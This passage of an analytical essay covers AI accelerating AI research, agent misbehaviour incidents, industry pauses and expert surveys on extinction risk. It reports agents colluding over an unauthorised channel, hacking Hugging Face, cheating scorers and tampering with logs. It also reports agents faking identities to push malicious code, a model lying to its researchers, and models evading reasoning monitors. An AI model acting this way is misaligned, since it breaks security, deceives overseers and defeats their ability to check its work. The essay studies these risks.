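Two months later METR reached a different conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing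 power for training was not the cause.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other ways of doing the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Much also depends on three unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue for one sudden improvement with no change in the underlying rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.)

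Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. METR also lists reasons its conclusion might be wrong in either direction. For example, Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent pace look like a bigger change than it was.

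Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of the researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

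$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}$$

With the same computing power, tripling the rate therefore requires nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The agreement with Cotra's figure only weakly supports either number, because hers rests on guesses about how research works and the employees' figure comes partly from informal polls, which METR found hard to interpret.

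Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the amount of research done in a month, and each new generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first generation takes 12 months, the next three take 9, about 7 and about 5 months, and an endless series of generations would fit into four years. If each generation instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, the first 12 months are followed by 15 and then almost 19, so progress slows down even if machines do all the work.

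Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation.

OpenAI's data are more modest. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's specialists also said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its recent models. One thought he was still better than the agents at recognising promising ideas, but was not at all sure this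 would last.

AI is therefore very probably speeding up AI research, and at one company the effect may be large. A year of doubled progress could be a single jump or the start of a continuing acceleration, so it would not be enough to show that research is getting "ever faster".

### Goals that conflict with ours

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

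Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked.

This attack supports Hawking's view that the danger lies in competence rather than malice. The agents were pursuing a goal people had given them, and another company's security was in the way. A drive for a high score explains their actions without any wish to survive or to harm people. But the attack also gives some support to Omohundro's argument, since the agents sought access and allies to help with an unrelated goal.

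The agents did not all behave the same way. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one that refused to take part and called what another was doing malicious. The attack does not show how far the rest would have gone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants independent investigations to answer, along with whether particular training had rewarded the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take months.

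Some of the misbehaviour seen in AI agents comes from how the tests are designed. According to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In one of the worst cases, an agent created fake identities and tried to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. The institute found that the setup of some tasks made the goal difficult or impossible to reach, and some agents responded by looking for another way. Testers can correct such tasks, but people will also give AI impossible tasks in ordinary use.

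At the end of September, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model did not meet requirements for staying within its task, getting permission and communicating with the user. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model reportedly tried to deceive the company's researchers.

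A model might give a false account of its work because it has a plan to hide, or because its training rewarded accounts that looked successful. The developer has good reason to withhold the model in either case, but only a hidden plan would suggest that the model has lasting goals of its own. The two causes may be getting harder to tell apart. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Researchers infer motives largely from tests and written reasoning, so both changes weaken their evidence.

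These incidents show that present systems sometimes do things their developers have forbidden, and that many copies of a system can cooperate in doing them. They do not show that the systems seek power for its own sake, or that a more capable system would inevitably destroy its makers.

### Can people slow it down?

Hawking's fourth premise was that biological evolution is too slow for people to keep up. Companies and governments can respond much faster than people evolve, and in 2026 several did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

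On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Commercial pressure is strong too. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the doubled pace at Amodei's own company, which was preparing what could be the largest share sale ever. Within two months of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the company's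 "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Short pauses also do little to offset a large acceleration. A company that doubled its pace but stopped for two weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 100 weeks. A pause helps more if developers use it to make the next system safer. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because of the July attack.

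Anthropic set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

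This disagreement points to a practical obstacle to restraint, which is that rivals cannot see how fast a laboratory is improving its unreleased models. Under earlier agreements, inspectors could count missiles and scientists could measure banned gases in the air. Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing information about AI, and OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to report signs of self-improvement. But Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. His reason for secrecy is fair, but secrecy makes any agreement to slow down harder to verify.

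### How likely experts think extinction is

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences about the dangers of AI. Katja Grace, whose anthropic argument appeared earlier, led the surveys.

| Survey | Responses | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Human-level AI has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |
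| 2022 | 738 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | The same as the first 2023 outcome, within 100 years | 5% |

The response totals are for each whole survey, and only some respondents answered each question about extinction. The answers also depended on the wording. The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI was twice the median for the same outcomes from any AI-related cause, even though the broader category includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two versions, but the result still suggests that many had no settled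 estimate and that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The 5 per cent is not an estimate of extinction alone, because disempowerment also includes futures in which people survive without control of their lives.

About 15 per cent of those invited to the 2023 survey responded. People worried about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. Expertise in building AI also differs from expertise in forecasting its effects on society.

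*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament compared the forecasts of 80 specialists in various dangers with those of 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants estimated the chance that fewer than 5,000 people would be alive at some point before 2100 and then spent months trying to persuade one another.

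| Extinction by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Because of AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| From any cause | 6% | 1% |

In the first row, the specialists are people who study AI. They thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Superforecasters have the better record on ordinary questions, but forecasters can learn from their mistakes on those because similar questions recur, while nobody has had feedback on a prediction of human extinction.

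A follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), paired 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The two groups were much closer about the next 1,000 years. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a severe decline in human wellbeing because of AI at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might happen, and METR's findings are directly relevant to that question.

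The institute later checked some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This gives reason to doubt their confidence about timing. It is weaker evidence that the specialists are right about extinction, because participants who forecast the near future well were no more or less worried about the distant future than the others.

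### From one species to all of them

A 5 per cent probability that AI will destroy humanity, even if exactly right, is consistent with two very different outcomes for other civilisations. Each civilisation that builds advanced AI might have its own 5 per cent chance of destruction, in which case about 950,000 out of a million would survive. Alternatively, some fact about intelligence might make AI either fatal to every civilisation or harmless to all, and we might be 95 per cent sure that it is harmless. In that case, either all million would survive or none would. The surveys had no question about which of these possibilities respondents had in mind.

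The evidence from 2026 suggests that much of humanity's risk depends on local conditions, including how a few companies train their models, whether those companies trust one another, what investors expect and whether governments cooperate. Another species might have one laboratory instead of several, or take a thousand years over a step that took us ten. We could therefore infer little about such a species even from a 90 per cent risk to humanity, unless the danger came from something that all advanced AI shares. Omohundro's argument provides the best candidate for a shared cause, because it is meant to apply to almost any goal. But the Hugging Face attack tests the argument only on systems that companies on one planet trained in similar ways, so even 1,200 agents behaving alike would amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent pieces of evidence.
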